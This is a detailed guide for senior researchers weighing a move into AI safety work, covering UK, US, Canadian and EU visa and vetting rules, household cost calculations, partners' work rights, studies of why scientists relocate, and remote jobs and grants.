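Migrants with permanent residence, known in Britain as settlement or indefinite leave to remain, no longer need a visa or have to pay the surcharge. Under the rules at the start of December 2026, Skilled Workers can normally apply after five years and Global Talent holders after three or five, depending on their field and endorsement. According to svoi-uk's *Global Talent visa* (2026), anyone endorsed by an academic body, whether as a leader or a potential leader, can apply after three years.

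The government plans to replace these periods during 2027. Lewis Silkin's *Home Office Sets Out Revised Earned Settlement Framework* (2026) describes a standard wait of ten years. Someone who earned at least £50,271 in three of the past five years could settle after five, and someone who earned at least £125,141 in three of the past four could settle after three. Members of a "Highest Talent Group" could also settle after three years, but the government hasn't decided who belongs to it. Someone who breached immigration rules would wait twenty years.

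On a Skilled Worker visa, a postdoc earning £45,000 would wait ten years to settle, instead of the current five. A senior research associate at the Alan Turing Institute would still wait five years, and someone on UK AISI's top salary could settle after three. Lewis Silkin thinks the Home Office will probably count taxable earnings, so pension contributions could take a researcher on £126,000 below the threshold for settling after three years and add two years to her wait.

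In *How earned settlement will affect UK research*, Salmon (2026) predicts that Global Talent visa holders will probably keep the three-year route to settlement. He also warns that the government intends to apply the changes to people already in Britain. If the Highest Talent Group turns out to exclude most academics, a mathematician earning £70,000 who moved expecting to settle after three years might have to wait five.

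None of this was law on 1 December, when Richmond Chambers' *Earned Settlement* (2026) described it as intended policy. The government expected to publish the first rules that month. A related change takes effect on 26 March 2027, when applicants on many routes will need a higher standard of English.

### A visa doesn't clear anyone for a government post

UK AISI can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and will sponsor their visas, according to its careers page on 23 November 2026. But some posts require security vetting, which foreign applicants may not pass. Two of the main levels, the Counter Terrorist Check and Security Check clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, the highest level, usually requires at least ten.

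Three of the institute's advertisements show how much this matters. Suppose a foreign professor arrives in Britain on a Global Talent visa in January 2027, the institute advertises the three posts again on the same terms, and her research fits each of them.

She could apply at once for a post like the one in the AI Security Institute's Misuse Red Team, for which applications closed on 30 September 2026. The team attacks AI models' safeguards to find weaknesses. It was hiring up to the level of principal scientist and accepted applicants of any nationality. The successful candidate needed a criminal record check and the government's baseline checks before starting, neither of which had a stated residence period. However, the institute had a "strong preference" for people eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check, so she might lose to an equally good candidate who had lived in Britain longer.

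She would probably have to wait until January 2029 for a post like *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, which the institute advertised in 2025. This team studies where AI is heading and briefs ministers and officials. The job required Security Check clearance, with at least two years' residence, and a willingness to go through Developed Vetting if necessary. In 2029 she would still be eight years short of the usual residence for Developed Vetting, which might cause difficulty if her work later required it.

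The third post, *Research Scientist - Chem Bio*, would be out of the professor's reach for much longer. The job involved working out when AI models become dangerous in chemistry and biology, and it required getting and keeping Developed Vetting. The institute was usually open to all nationalities but made an exception for this job because that clearance is "largely restricted to UK nationals". The professor could probably become a British citizen several years before she reached ten years' residence in January 2037, so residence would delay her for longer than nationality.

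A British professor returning from fifteen years in California would need no visa, but she might not meet the residence requirement for the second and third posts when she arrives. Vetting officers can sometimes make exceptions, so the institute describes the required periods as usual rather than fixed. Either professor would have a better chance at UK AISI after spending two years at a British university.

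The institute's non-technical roles have different rules. Applicants must meet the civil service's nationality requirements, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, settlement in Britain or EU settled status. An Indian policy researcher would meet them as a Commonwealth citizen but would still need permission to work. A Brazilian or American would usually have to settle in Britain first. Applicants whose work falls between research and policy should ask how the institute has classified the post.

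### American and EU posts for citizens

Most US government jobs are closed to foreigners, whatever visa they hold. A 1976 executive order reserves the ordinary federal civil service for US citizens and nationals, though an agency may hire someone else if it can't find a qualified citizen. Annual spending laws also restrict which non-citizens the government can pay, with exceptions for some permanent residents and refugees. Security clearances normally require citizenship.

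This rules the São Paulo professor out of most staff jobs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. An O-1A would let her work for a nonprofit that advises the centre, but not for the centre itself as a civil servant. Some scientific posts fall outside the ordinary civil service, so the eligibility section of each vacancy notice is worth reading.

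The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces EU law on general-purpose AI models, hires many of its technical specialists on temporary contracts. Under EU staff rules, they must be citizens of a member state unless the Commission authorises an exception. A researcher without EU citizenship can't count on an exception, and a Belgian work permit doesn't meet the citizenship requirement. She might still work on the same questions for an outside organisation that the AI Office pays for research.

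Many Brazilians have Portuguese or Italian ancestry, and some can claim citizenship through a grandparent. If the professor can, citizenship would let her apply to the AI Office and work anywhere in the EU without a permit. She should check whether she qualifies before she spends money on visas, because citizenship claims can take years.

### Canada

Canada's AI safety researchers are concentrated in Montreal. The city has Mila, a large academic AI institute, and LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI. In 2024, the government set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which funds much of its research at other institutions.

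Since 2017, Canada has let foreign researchers work at a public university without a work permit for up to 120 days once a year, if the university invites them. Brazilians may still need a visitor visa. A professor could try working in Montreal for a summer between terms, and people who might later hire her could work with her first.

For a longer stay in Canada, an employer can use the Global Talent Stream, which is unrelated to Britain's Global Talent visa. As of 2025, the employer paid C$1,000. The government aimed to approve the job in two weeks and the work permit in another two. The stream covers a list of technical occupations that includes mathematicians and software engineers. The permit names the employer, so a researcher who changes employers needs a new permit.

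Permanent residence doesn't require a sponsor, but the selection system favours younger applicants. Express Entry, the main federal scheme, ranks people by points for age, education, languages and experience. Points for age fall through the thirties and reach zero at 45, the São Paulo professor's age. A doctorate and good English would earn her many points, and strong French would add more, but a 29-year-old postdoc with the same languages might easily outrank her.

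Express Entry also excludes people who intend to live in Quebec, because the province selects its own permanent immigrants, with great weight on French. This complicates moves to LawZero and Mila, which are both in Montreal. Researchers joining either one should ask about Quebec's requirements before assuming that a temporary permit will lead to permanent residence.

In its November 2025 budget, Canada's federal government promised C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad, mostly through universities. It also promised a faster route for holders of American H-1B visas. A professor who wants to stay in academia may find the university money more useful than any visa change, because it could pay for a permanent post and a research group.

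### The European Union

Each EU country issues its own permits, but most follow two EU laws. One sets the rules for the EU Blue Card, which is for highly qualified employees, and the other for a permit for researchers whom a university or other research organisation agrees to host. Denmark and Ireland follow neither law.

A 2021 EU law requires Blue Card applicants to have a job offer of at least six months and a salary that meets a national minimum, which each country sets at between 1 and 1.6 times its average salary. Germany's normal minimum for 2026 is €50,700. During the first year, a country may check a change of employer before allowing it. After that, it can at most require the holder to notify the authorities, which makes the Blue Card less restrictive than the British Skilled Worker visa.

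Under a 2016 EU law, the researcher permit requires a hosting agreement that describes the research project. The law doesn't set a minimum salary, so the permit can suit a visiting professor with her own grant. She can also do part of the research in other member states, and stay for at least nine months after the project ends to look for work or start a business. A campaigning group or small startup may not qualify as a host, in which case it would have to use the Blue Card.

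Finding a safety job in the EU is harder than getting permission to work there. Few of the organisations on the 80,000 Hours list are in Europe outside Britain, and the AI Office hires only EU citizens. Several AI companies have research offices in Zurich, but Switzerland isn't in the EU and has its own quotas for foreign workers. Most senior researchers who want to move to the EU therefore have to persuade a university to support safety research instead of joining an existing team.

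In May 2025 the European Commission announced Choose Europe for Science, a package of €500 million over three years to attract researchers. The European Research Council, which funds individual scientists, also raised the extra start-up money for grant winners who move to the EU from €1 million to €2 million. A mathematician who won one of its grants could hire several people to work on the theory of agents, and her university would sponsor her permit.

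### The routes compared

The British entries below reflect rules and fees between April and August 2026. UK Visas and Immigration's *Immigration Rules archive* (2026) lists one version of the rules as ending on 29 November. A new version appears to have taken effect the next day, so applicants should check for changes. The Canadian and EU entries are as of 2025. Vetting and citizenship requirements for particular posts apply in addition to all these rules.

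| Route | Speed | Government charges | Dependence on one employer | Nationality limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Global Talent | Up to 8 weeks for endorsement, then about 3 for the visa | £766 each, plus health surcharge | None | No general limit |
| UK Skilled Worker | About 3 weeks, plus 8 if the employer needs a licence | £819 or £1,618 each, plus health surcharge and employer's charges | High: a new employer must sponsor her | Extra clearance for many nationalities in sensitive research |
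| Canada, Global Talent Stream | Target of 2 weeks for the job and 2 for the permit | C$1,000 for the employer, about C$240 for the worker | High: the permit names the employer | No general limit |
| Canada, Express Entry | Target of 6 months after an invitation | C$1,525 per adult | None | No general limit, but excludes people moving to Quebec |
| EU Blue Card | Up to 90 days | Set by each country | Moderate in the first year, then low | For non-EU citizens |
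| EU researcher permit | Up to 90 days | Set by each country | High during the project: depends on the host | For non-EU citizens |

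## Working out what a move does to a household

A salary of $350,000 in Berkeley would be a very large raise for almost any professor. But tax takes nearly a third of it, rent is high, and the visa may stop her partner from working. To see what an offer is worth, a family can work out how much more money it would have left each year:

> change = new take-home pay − old take-home pay − partner's lost take-home pay − added living costs − lost pension value − (one-off moving costs ÷ years of stay)

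Take-home pay is pay after tax. Added living costs are mostly housing, childcare, schooling and healthcare. If something improves, such as the pension, the family adds the gain rather than subtracting it.

At the break-even salary, the change is zero. Her new take-home pay then exactly covers everything else in the formula: her old take-home pay, her partner's losses, the extra costs, the lost pension and a year's share of the moving costs. Turning that take-home figure back into a salary is fiddly because tax rates rise with pay, but there is a good shortcut:

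> break-even salary = salary offered − (change ÷ share she keeps of each extra dollar)

A Californian with a family and a salary between about $200,000 and $350,000 keeps roughly 64 cents of each extra dollar. If a move would leave her household $64,000 a year better off, she could take a pay cut of about $100,000 before the family lost money.

### From Amsterdam to Berkeley or London

Suppose a professor in Amsterdam earns €110,000 and her partner earns €60,000. They have children aged seven and ten. After Dutch tax, she takes home about €67,000 and her partner about €44,000. She has an offer of £130,000 from UK AISI and one of $350,000 in Berkeley, which is the middle of METR's range for research posts in March 2026.

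The tax figures are estimates from published rates, mostly for 2026. The living costs are round assumptions for a family renting three bedrooms, so anyone with an offer should replace them with quotes. The assumed exchange rates are $1.15 to the euro and €1.15 to the pound. The table includes Bengaluru for a later example.

| Yearly cost | Amsterdam | Bengaluru | Berkeley | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
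| Housing | $36,000 | $6,000 | $66,000 | $56,000 |
| Childcare and school | $8,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 | $12,000 |
| Healthcare | $5,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 | $1,000 |
| Food and transport | $22,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $23,000 |
| **Total** | **$71,000** | **$24,000** | **$126,000** | **$92,000** |

The family expects to stay five years. If the partner is allowed to work, we assume they spend a year job-hunting and then four years earning their old take-home pay, so they lose a fifth of that pay over the five years. In Berkeley the partner would need a salary of about $90,000 to take home as much as in Amsterdam, because a couple's joint income puts the second salary in a high tax bracket.

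The professor's Dutch employer pays the equivalent of $20,000 a year into her pension. The Berkeley employer would pay $10,000, and UK AISI about £21,600. Moving to Berkeley costs $40,000. Moving to London costs £30,000, including the £21,174 that a family of four pays for five-year Global Talent visas and the health surcharge.

| | Amsterdam to Berkeley, partner works | Amsterdam to Berkeley, partner barred | Bengaluru to Berkeley, partner barred | Amsterdam to London, partner works |
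|---|---|---|---|---|
| New take-home pay | $242,000 | $242,000 | $242,000 | £81,000 |
| Old take-home pay | −$77,000 | −$77,000 | −$25,000 | −£58,000 |
| Partner's lost pay | −$10,000 | −$51,000 | −$15,000 | −£8,000 |
| Added living costs | −$55,000 | −$55,000 | −$102,000 | −£16,000 |
| Pension | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | +$6,000 | +£7,000 |
| Moving costs per year | −$8,000 | −$8,000 | −$8,000 | −£6,000 |
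| **Yearly change** | **+$82,000** | **+$41,000** | **+$98,000** | **£0** |
| **Break-even salary** | **$220,000** | **$285,000** | **$195,000** | **£130,000** |

If her partner can work, the Berkeley job leaves the family about $82,000 a year better off than in Amsterdam. At FAR.AI's highest advertised salary of $190,000, the same family would be about $20,000 a year worse off.

In London, a raise of more than a third before tax leaves the family no better off. They would have £7,000 less to spend each year, because the pension gain arrives only at retirement. She would keep only 53p of each extra pound she negotiated. Even UK AISI's top salary of £145,000 would improve the result by only about £8,000 a year.

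The gain depends heavily on how long the family stays. If they left Berkeley after one year, all the moving costs and all of the partner's job-hunting would fall in that year, and the gain would shrink from $82,000 to about $9,000. A professor who wants to try the work for a year may therefore do better to leave her family at home, or to wait for a sabbatical that pays part of her old salary.

### If the partner can't work

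If the visa bars the partner from working for the whole stay, the partner's lost pay rises from $10,000 to $51,000 a year. The family would still gain about $41,000 a year, or up to $59,000 if the partner took over the after-school care. But the break-even salary rises to $285,000, well above $250,000, the bottom of METR's range for research posts in March.

Over five years, the bar on the partner working costs this family about $205,000, about twice the $100,000 H-1B fee, which has had far more attention. An employer would pay that fee, but the family bears the loss of the second income. The formula leaves out the difficulty the partner may have returning to a profession after five years away.

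Suppose a professor in Bengaluru takes home the equivalent of $25,000 and her partner $15,000. Even with the partner barred from working, the Berkeley job leaves them $98,000 a year better off, more than twice their previous combined take-home pay. If they return to India, that money will buy more there than in California.

She would need an American salary of about $195,000 to break even, only $25,000 less than the Amsterdam professor whose partner works would need. She earned much less in India, but her expenses were also much lower, and in Berkeley she would pay the same rent as everyone else. At $190,000 she would earn several times her Indian salary and still save slightly less than at home.

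None of these figures includes equity, which could make a frontier lab's offer far better.

### When a partner may work

In the United States, a partner's right to work depends on which visa the researcher holds. The O-1A is often the best visa for a senior researcher, but it is one of the most restrictive for a partner who wants to work.

| Researcher's visa | Partner's status | May the partner work? | Time to get permission |
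|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B | H-4 | Only after approval of the researcher's green-card petition, or certain extensions beyond six years | About 4.5 to 11 months (September 2026) |
| O-1A | O-3 | No | Not available |
| J-1 | J-2 | Yes, with a permit, but not to support the J-1 visitor | Usually several months after arrival |
| E-3 (Australians) | E-3 dependant | Yes | None |
| H-1B1 (Singaporeans and Chileans) | H-4 | No | Not available |
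| TN (Canadians and Mexicans) | TD | No | Not available |
| UK Global Talent | Dependant | Yes, in almost any job | None once the visa starts |
| UK Skilled Worker | Dependant | Yes, in almost any job | None once the visa starts |

The O-3, J-2, TD and British entries follow the rules at the start of 2026. ETV Bharat's *US Tightens Immigration Rules, Ends Auto Renewal Of Work Permits* (2026) confirms that partners in the E category don't need a separate work permit. Documented (2026) lists H-1B1 partners among those who can't get a work permit. A Singaporean who chose the H-1B1 to avoid the H-1B fee and quota might therefore give up her partner's income.

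Estimates of the wait for an H-4 permit vary. Documented reported in March 2026 that the official estimate was 5.5 months. The range in the table comes from *H-4 Visa and H-4 EAD*, a guide by Beyond Border, which sells visa services.

A researcher can shorten the wait by starting her green-card petition early, which she can do before she moves if she qualifies for the EB-1A or a national-interest waiver. If the petition has been approved by the time she arrives on an H-1B, her partner can apply for a work permit straight away. If she arrives on an O-1A, her partner must wait until the family can apply for the green cards themselves, which for someone born in India takes about three years even in the EB-1 queue.

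An Indian-born researcher whose partner wants to work may therefore be better off with an H-1B from a cap-exempt nonprofit than with an O-1A, as long as the $100,000 fee remains blocked. If her partner doesn't want a job, the O-1A is still the safer choice.

Keeping an H-4 work permit has become harder. According to National Herald's *US ends automatic work-permit renewals, green card backlog draws 63 lawmakers*, partners who renewed on time could keep working for up to 540 days while they waited. Financial Express' *Between 20,000 and 33,000 work permits could expire* reports that a final rule of 14 October 2026 ended this for renewals filed since 30 October 2025. A court had criticised the government for introducing the change without consultation, but Hindustan Times' *H-1B spouses get limited court relief* reports that the court's September ruling covered only the seven people who sued.

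Partners can file for renewal up to 180 days early. Even then, if the renewal takes eleven months, the partner has to stop work for about five, which would cost the Amsterdam family about $21,000. In July 2026, Weinstock Immigration Lawyers, an American law firm, put the wait for a renewal filed on its own at 6 to 15.5 months. The firm found that filing the renewal with the researcher's H-1B extension, and paying for fast processing of the extension, often brought an answer within weeks or a few months. The researcher therefore has good reason to ask her employer to file the two together.

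The government could also end the H-4 work permit. *US revives plan to end work permits for some H-4 spouses* (Raj, 2026) reports that the plan is on the government's agenda as a long-term action, with no proposed rule yet. A similar plan during President Trump's first term never took effect. A cautious family would still check that it could live on one income.

The lawyer married to the mathematics professor from São Paulo would not be allowed to work in the United States as the partner of an O-1A holder. In Britain the lawyer could work from the first day, though not yet as a solicitor or barrister. The five-year calculation for London may be too optimistic about such a partner, who could need much longer than a year to earn as much as before.

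### Children, parents and visits home

American dependant visas cover unmarried children under 21. At 21 they need their own visa, usually a student visa, even if they have lived in California since primary school. Children on H-4 visas can't get work permits, as Documented notes, so a teenager can't take a summer job.

Green-card queues make this much worse for some families. A ten-year-old whose parents were both born in India would be 22 when her family reached the front of the EB-2 queue, if the wait stayed at twelve years. American law lets families subtract from the child's age the time the government spent deciding the petition, but not the years in the queue. In EB-1, where the wait is about three years, she would get her green card at 13.

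In Britain, a child must normally be under 18 when she first applies as a dependant, but she can usually extend her stay as an adult while she still depends on her parents. A family could therefore take a nineteen-year-old to California but not to London, whereas a child who arrives in London at 16 could normally stay with the family past 21. University could be expensive, because students whose families haven't yet settled usually pay overseas fees, which are often more than twice the home rate.

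Researchers generally can't bring their parents. None of the American work visas in the table covers them, and only US citizens aged 21 or over can sponsor them. Citizenship normally takes five years after getting a green card. Until then, parents can visit, usually for up to six months at a time. Britain has a route for dependent parents, but the researcher must normally have settled first, and the parents must need long-term care that they can't get or afford at home. A forty-five-year-old with parents in their seventies may have to choose between the job and looking after them.

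Visiting parents can also put an application at risk. An O-1A holder who leaves the United States while her green-card application is pending normally abandons it, unless she first gets advance parole, a travel document. H-1B holders can usually travel without it if they have a valid visa. Anyone who has applied to change status, such as from J-1 to H-1B, should normally stay in the country until the government decides. In Britain, leaving the country while an extension application is pending usually cancels it.

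A researcher's family can have trouble returning to the US after a trip abroad. Relatives whose visas have expired must visit a consulate before they return, and Beyond Border reports that H-4 applicants now need an interview and face wider checks of their online activity. If a researcher takes her children home for a funeral, they could still be waiting there for their visas after she has received hers.

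Extensions may also become less predictable. In October 2026 the government proposed to stop relying on earlier approvals when it extends work visas, according to ETV Bharat. Officers would assess each extension from scratch, and a refusal in the fourth year could uproot the whole family.

### How family ties affect scientists' moves

*Foreign Born Scientists* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2012) reports results from GlobSci, the largest international survey of scientists' reasons for moving. The survey reached scientists in 16 countries who had published in biology, chemistry, earth science or materials science. About 41% of those invited replied, and the data on origins cover 17,182 people. Scientists who had moved abroad rated fourteen possible reasons for coming. Career prospects and outstanding colleagues ranked highest. Family reasons and fringe benefits ranked lowest in every country,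 which seems at first to suggest that family hardly matters.

By contrast, an average of 74.5% of those who had gone home rated personal or family reasons as important, compared with 45.3% for better job prospects, 18.1% for better pay and 7.5% for visa problems. Among Brazilians who had returned, the figure for personal or family reasons was 75.4%.

The two sets of answers are compatible because the survey asked only movers for their reasons, just as employers hear only from people who apply. A scientist who turned down a job in Boston because her husband couldn't work there would not have been asked. The survey is therefore much better evidence about why scientists go home than about who never left. It also dates from 2011, long before the current visa rules, and excludes China and computer science.

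Studies that follow people over time avoid some of this problem because they include those who stayed. *The mobility of elite life scientists* (Azoulay, Ganguli and Graff Zivin, 2017) followed 10,051 of the most accomplished life scientists in the United States. The scientists appeared unwilling to move while their children were between 14 and 17, mothers more so than fathers.

The timing of the moves is fairly convincing evidence that children were the cause. *Why Do Scientists Move (and Why Should We Care)?* (Ganguli, 2016) describes an earlier version of the study, for which Ganguli and her co-authors collected the children's birth years by hand. Moves of at least 50 miles jumped just before the oldest child started high school and again after the youngest finished. Shorter moves, which may not require a change of school, showed no such jumps. The pattern held after the researchers accounted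 for each scientist's productivity.

All of those moves were within one country. A family that changes countries may also change language, curriculum and exam system, so the effect of an international move could well be larger. The Amsterdam family's older child is ten, so they have about four years before the hardest period begins. If they wait longer than that, they may end up waiting until the younger child turns 18, eleven years from now.

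### Two careers in one household

Most professors have a partner whose job a move would affect. *Dual-Career Academic Couples* (Schiebinger, Henderson and Gilmartin, 2008) surveyed 9,043 full-time faculty at 13 leading American research universities and found that 72% had an employed partner. Half of those partners were also academics.

Among faculty with academic partners, 54% of women and 41% of men thought the relationship had made it harder for them to move. When women in these couples refused an outside offer, the most common reason was that their partner couldn't find a satisfactory job nearby. For men it was a good counteroffer from their current university, closely followed by a partner or children who didn't want to go.

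Schiebinger and colleagues cite internal studies at two universities in which the partner's employment came first or second among the reasons recruitment failed, on lists that also included salary and housing. AI safety employers that lose candidates after making generous offers may have lost them for the same reason, and raising the offer won't necessarily help.

The survey also suggests why moving might be especially hard for senior women. Among full professors who were the first recruited in a couple that a university hired together, 53% of women had a partner who was also a full professor, compared with 19% of men. A senior woman is therefore more likely to need two senior jobs in the same place. However, these couples had all found jobs together, so they may not represent those who gave up.

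Data on whole populations also support this. *Moving to Opportunity, Together* (Jayachandran, Nassal and colleagues, 2025) used official records to follow couples who moved to a different local labour market in Germany or Sweden. In the five years after the move, men's earnings rose by about 10% in Germany and 6% in Sweden, while women's barely changed. Single men and single women gained equally from moving, so the difference seems to come from how couples decide on a move.

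Jayachandran and colleagues found that in Germany, men gained more from moving even in couples where the woman had the higher earning potential. This suggests that German couples do not simply follow the higher earner, who is more often the man. The researchers estimate that German couples act as if a euro earned by the woman were worth about half a euro earned by the man, and Swedish couples as if it were worth about 80 cents.

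This matters for the household calculation, which counts both incomes equally. If a male professor in Amsterdam had the Berkeley offer, and the couple treated his wife's income as the average German couple does, they would count her $51,000 loss as only about $25,000. The move would seem to gain them $66,000 a year instead of the actual $41,000. Couples can avoid this mistake by writing down both incomes in full before they discuss whose career comes first.

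The German and Swedish couples were moving within a country where both partners could work. They were also fairly young. NBER's *Gender, Career Opportunities, and the Relocation Decisions of Couples* notes that at least one partner was between 25 and 45. When a couple moves to California on an O-1A, one career may also stop because the visa holder's spouse can't work on dependent status.

### Who finds it hardest to move

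The evidence is mixed on whether having two careers in itself keeps couples from moving. Vidal, Perales and colleagues compared long-distance moves in Britain, Australia, Germany and Sweden and found, according to Population Europe, that couples with two earners moved less than those in which only the man worked. But Shauman and Xie, in *Geographic mobility of scientists*, found no such effect among scientists with doctorates in the 1990 American census. They did find that children limited women's moves more than men's. According to Ganguli's summary of their work, children of any age made women less likely to move, while for men mainly children in high school had this effect.

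Counts of who migrates also give mixed results. In the Middle East and North Africa, *Analysing Scientific Mobility and Collaboration in the Middle East and North Africa* (2020) found that the ratio of men to women was on average 2.5 times as high among migrant researchers as among all researchers. In Germany, *International Migration in Academia and Citation Performance* (2021) found that in the most male-dominated fields, women made up a larger share of migrants than of researchers who stayed. Both studies inferred moves from the addresses on published papers, which don't record whether a researcher had a partner or children. The women who moved from Germany might have been unusually free to go or had more reason to leave.

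Together, the studies suggest that mothers find moving harder than fathers do, but not that women in general find it harder than men. A childless woman of forty-five, for example, may be freer to move than a father of two teenagers.

The effect of age is harder to separate from that of family. Nature reported Chiara Franzoni's unpublished analysis of the GlobSci data, in which 61% of postdocs in the United States had grown up abroad, compared with 35% of professors. People may move less as they get older, but the gap could also exist because many foreign postdocs go home before they become professors, or because fewer foreigners came when today's professors were young.

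Older researchers tend to have more of the ties that make moving hard, such as teenage children, ageing parents and a partner with an established career. But these ties don't increase steadily with age. The studies of American life scientists imply that a professor of 55 whose youngest child has just left school may be easier to recruit than one of 45, though she may by then have parents who need her nearby.

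## Doing the work without relocating

A professor who can't move, or whose partner can't, may still be able to work on AI safety. She could take a remote job with a safety nonprofit, win a grant and stay at her own university, visit a hub for a few months, or look for a research centre in her own region. These options all avoid most of the cost of moving a family, but they differ in who pays her and how often she sees other safety researchers.

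### Senior research jobs open to people abroad

Sixteen of the 45 organisations on the 80,000 Hours list hire remotely around the world, but few of them offer senior research posts on those terms.

The *Research Lead* job that FAR.AI advertised in July 2026 is the post closest to running a university research group. The lead chooses a research agenda, builds a team to pursue it and can direct grants to outsiders who extend it. FAR.AI can hire in most countries, and one track is for senior researchers who want to bring their own agenda. It accepts a strong record in mathematics or physics and doesn't require a doctorate. However, it doesn't want newcomers to AI safety, so the mathematics professor from São Paulo would need to do some safety research first.

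Applying takes about 50 hours over four to six weeks, mostly for a five-day paid trial. That is a lot of work for one application, but a professor could fit it between terms, unlike a ten-week fellowship. The trial would also let people in the field work with her.

The work at Epoch AI is mostly measurement, such as estimating which chips are in which data centres, and probably suits a statistician or an economist better than a pure mathematician. One jobs site lists Epoch AI's *Researcher / Senior Researcher* post as remote in the United States, although the organisation hires in many countries.

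The *Research Scientist for Manipulation Evals* at Apart Research would design tests of whether AI systems manipulate people. The European Commission's AI Office could use these tests to enforce EU law, so the job is one way for a researcher without EU citizenship to contribute to the office's work. Apart Research and four partners won a 36-month contract from the office for such evaluations, and a candidate may want to ask whether the job would continue after the contract ends.

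The São Paulo professor's best match is probably Timaeus, which uses geometry and statistical physics to study how neural networks learn. Its staff include people trained in algebraic geometry. It describes itself as remote-first, so staff don't have to work from its offices in Berkeley, London and Melbourne. In spring 2026 it was launching a fellows programme for tenured faculty who want to contribute without leaving their posts. She would need to ask whether the programme pays and how much time it requires.

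METR is much less flexible, although the 80,000 Hours list tags it for remote work. Its technical staff work in the Berkeley office three to five days a week. In a general-interest form from 2023, METR called remote work "not a complete dealbreaker" for technical roles. In June 2026, it expressed a strong preference for working in person in its *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement for a research post, but an exceptional candidate could still ask to work remotely.

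Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, a London post from 2025, allowed partly remote work only in rare cases. But in June 2026, Effective Altruism's opportunities board listed a fully remote research post, open worldwide to people with a doctorate or equivalent experience in fields such as mathematics, physics or neuroscience.

| Employer and post | Salary per year | Where staff can live | Shared working hours | Date |
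|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, research lead | $170,000–$270,000 | Most countries | None stated | July 2026 |
| Epoch AI, senior researcher | $168,000–$300,000 | Many countries from Pacific to Central European time | Overlap with California and Britain preferred | November 2026 |
| Apart Research, research scientist | $130,000–$200,000 | Anywhere, but Europe strongly preferred | EU time zones required | June 2026 |
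| Timaeus, research scientist | $80,000–$200,000 | Remote-first | Flexible | April 2026 |

Time zones exclude some people whom the location rules would allow. In April 2026 FAR.AI asked staff abroad to share two hours of the Berkeley working day, and it set the same requirement for its *Senior Research Engineer* post in June. Two shared hours would start at 1 or 2 p.m. in São Paulo and at 9:30 or 10:30 p.m. in Bengaluru, depending on the season. FAR.AI's August advertisement for scientists dropped the requirement, but they would still need to find time to talk to colleagues. Epoch AI's preferred range of time zones includes Lagos but not Nairobi or Bengaluru. A professor in Bengaluru would find European hours much easier, since 9 a.m. in Brussels is early afternoon there.

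### Contractors and employers of record

A nonprofit in Berkeley usually can't put a researcher in Brazil on its own payroll, because it has no legal presence there. It can pay her through an employer of record, a local firm that employs her on paper, runs the payroll and bills the nonprofit. Or it can hire her as a contractor who sends invoices and handles her own tax. FAR.AI employs people directly in the United States and Singapore, and uses both arrangements elsewhere.

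An employer of record gives a researcher the protections of local employment law, such as paid leave and contributions to a state pension. It also simplifies mortgage and rental applications. But employer contributions can be large, and she should ask whether the advertised salary includes them. If they equal 30% of her salary, a budget of $170,000 leaves a salary of about $131,000.

Contractors get more cash but fewer protections than employees. Timaeus adds 30% to contractors' pay instead of providing benefits, which comes to $36,000 on a base of $120,000. A contractor who spends $20,000 of that on a pension and $10,000 on health and disability insurance has $6,000 left to cover holidays, sick leave and any months without a contract. Full-time contractors with a single client also face a legal risk, because many countries treat them as employees whatever the contract calls them.

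Either way, she normally pays income tax in the country where she lives and works. The United States generally doesn't tax work that a foreigner does entirely outside the country, though it can tax the days she works there on a visit. Her university may be a bigger obstacle than tax, because many Brazilian public universities employ professors on exclusive contracts that restrict outside paid work. She may need permission or unpaid leave.

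Epoch AI usually pays in local currency and converts its dollar salaries at a one-year average exchange rate. This protects an employee in Brazil from sudden currency swings that would change the monthly income of a contractor who invoices in dollars.

Employers that hire remotely often pay less outside the hubs. The clearest example is a recruiting job, *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, which 80,000 Hours advertised in August 2026 with a salary range for each location. The amounts are a poor guide to research pay, but the differences show how one employer adjusts pay by location. The last column assumes about $1.32 to the pound, as in the Amsterdam family's budget.

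| Location | Salary range | Share of San Francisco pay |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | $136,000–$176,000 | 100% |
| Washington | $119,000–$155,000 | 88% |
| London | £84,000–£109,000 | 82% |
| Remote, United States | $104,000–$135,000 | 77% |
| Remote, other countries | £72,000–£94,000 | 70% |

Remote staff abroad earn about $46,000 less than their San Francisco colleagues at the middle of each range. That is less than the extra $55,000 a year the Amsterdam family would spend, from after-tax income, to live in Berkeley. The remote range is the same in Zurich and Bengaluru, but it buys far more in Bengaluru. Apart Research adjusts pay for the cost of living, so a candidate in a cheaper city should ask what she would be paid before she spends a week on a work trial.

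Timaeus makes a similar distinction by paying 25% more to people at its hubs. Its top salary of $200,000 includes this bonus, which implies about $160,000 for an equally senior employee elsewhere.

Not relocating affects a two-career family's finances far more than these discounts do. The Amsterdam professor needed at least $220,000 to break even in Berkeley. In a remote job with a similar pension, she breaks even at her present €110,000, or about $127,000, because her partner's job, the rent and the schools stay the same. FAR.AI's lowest salary for a research lead would leave her family better off in Amsterdam but worse off in Berkeley.

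### Grants for research at a home university

A professor who keeps her post can apply for a grant that pays for part of her time, and perhaps for a postdoc. Whether she can use such a grant depends especially on whether institutions in her country are eligible, whether the money can cover her own salary, and how much the university may take for overheads.

The Alignment Project, an international fund led by UK AISI, had generous rules on pay, relocation and immigration. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), it accepted institutions abroad and did not restrict nationality. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host institution for the length of the grant, which professors have but doctoral students usually don't. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* allowed grants to cover investigators' salaries for the time they spent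 on the project, and let the university claim 20% of labour costs as overheads without further paperwork.

As an invented example, suppose the São Paulo professor costs her university the equivalent of £50,000 a year and wants to spend half her time on agents for 18 months, with two postdocs who cost £35,000 a year each. Her time would cost £37,500 and theirs £105,000. Adding 20% for overheads (£28,500) and £19,000 for travel and computing brings the total to £190,000, well within the fund's range of £50,000 to £1 million.

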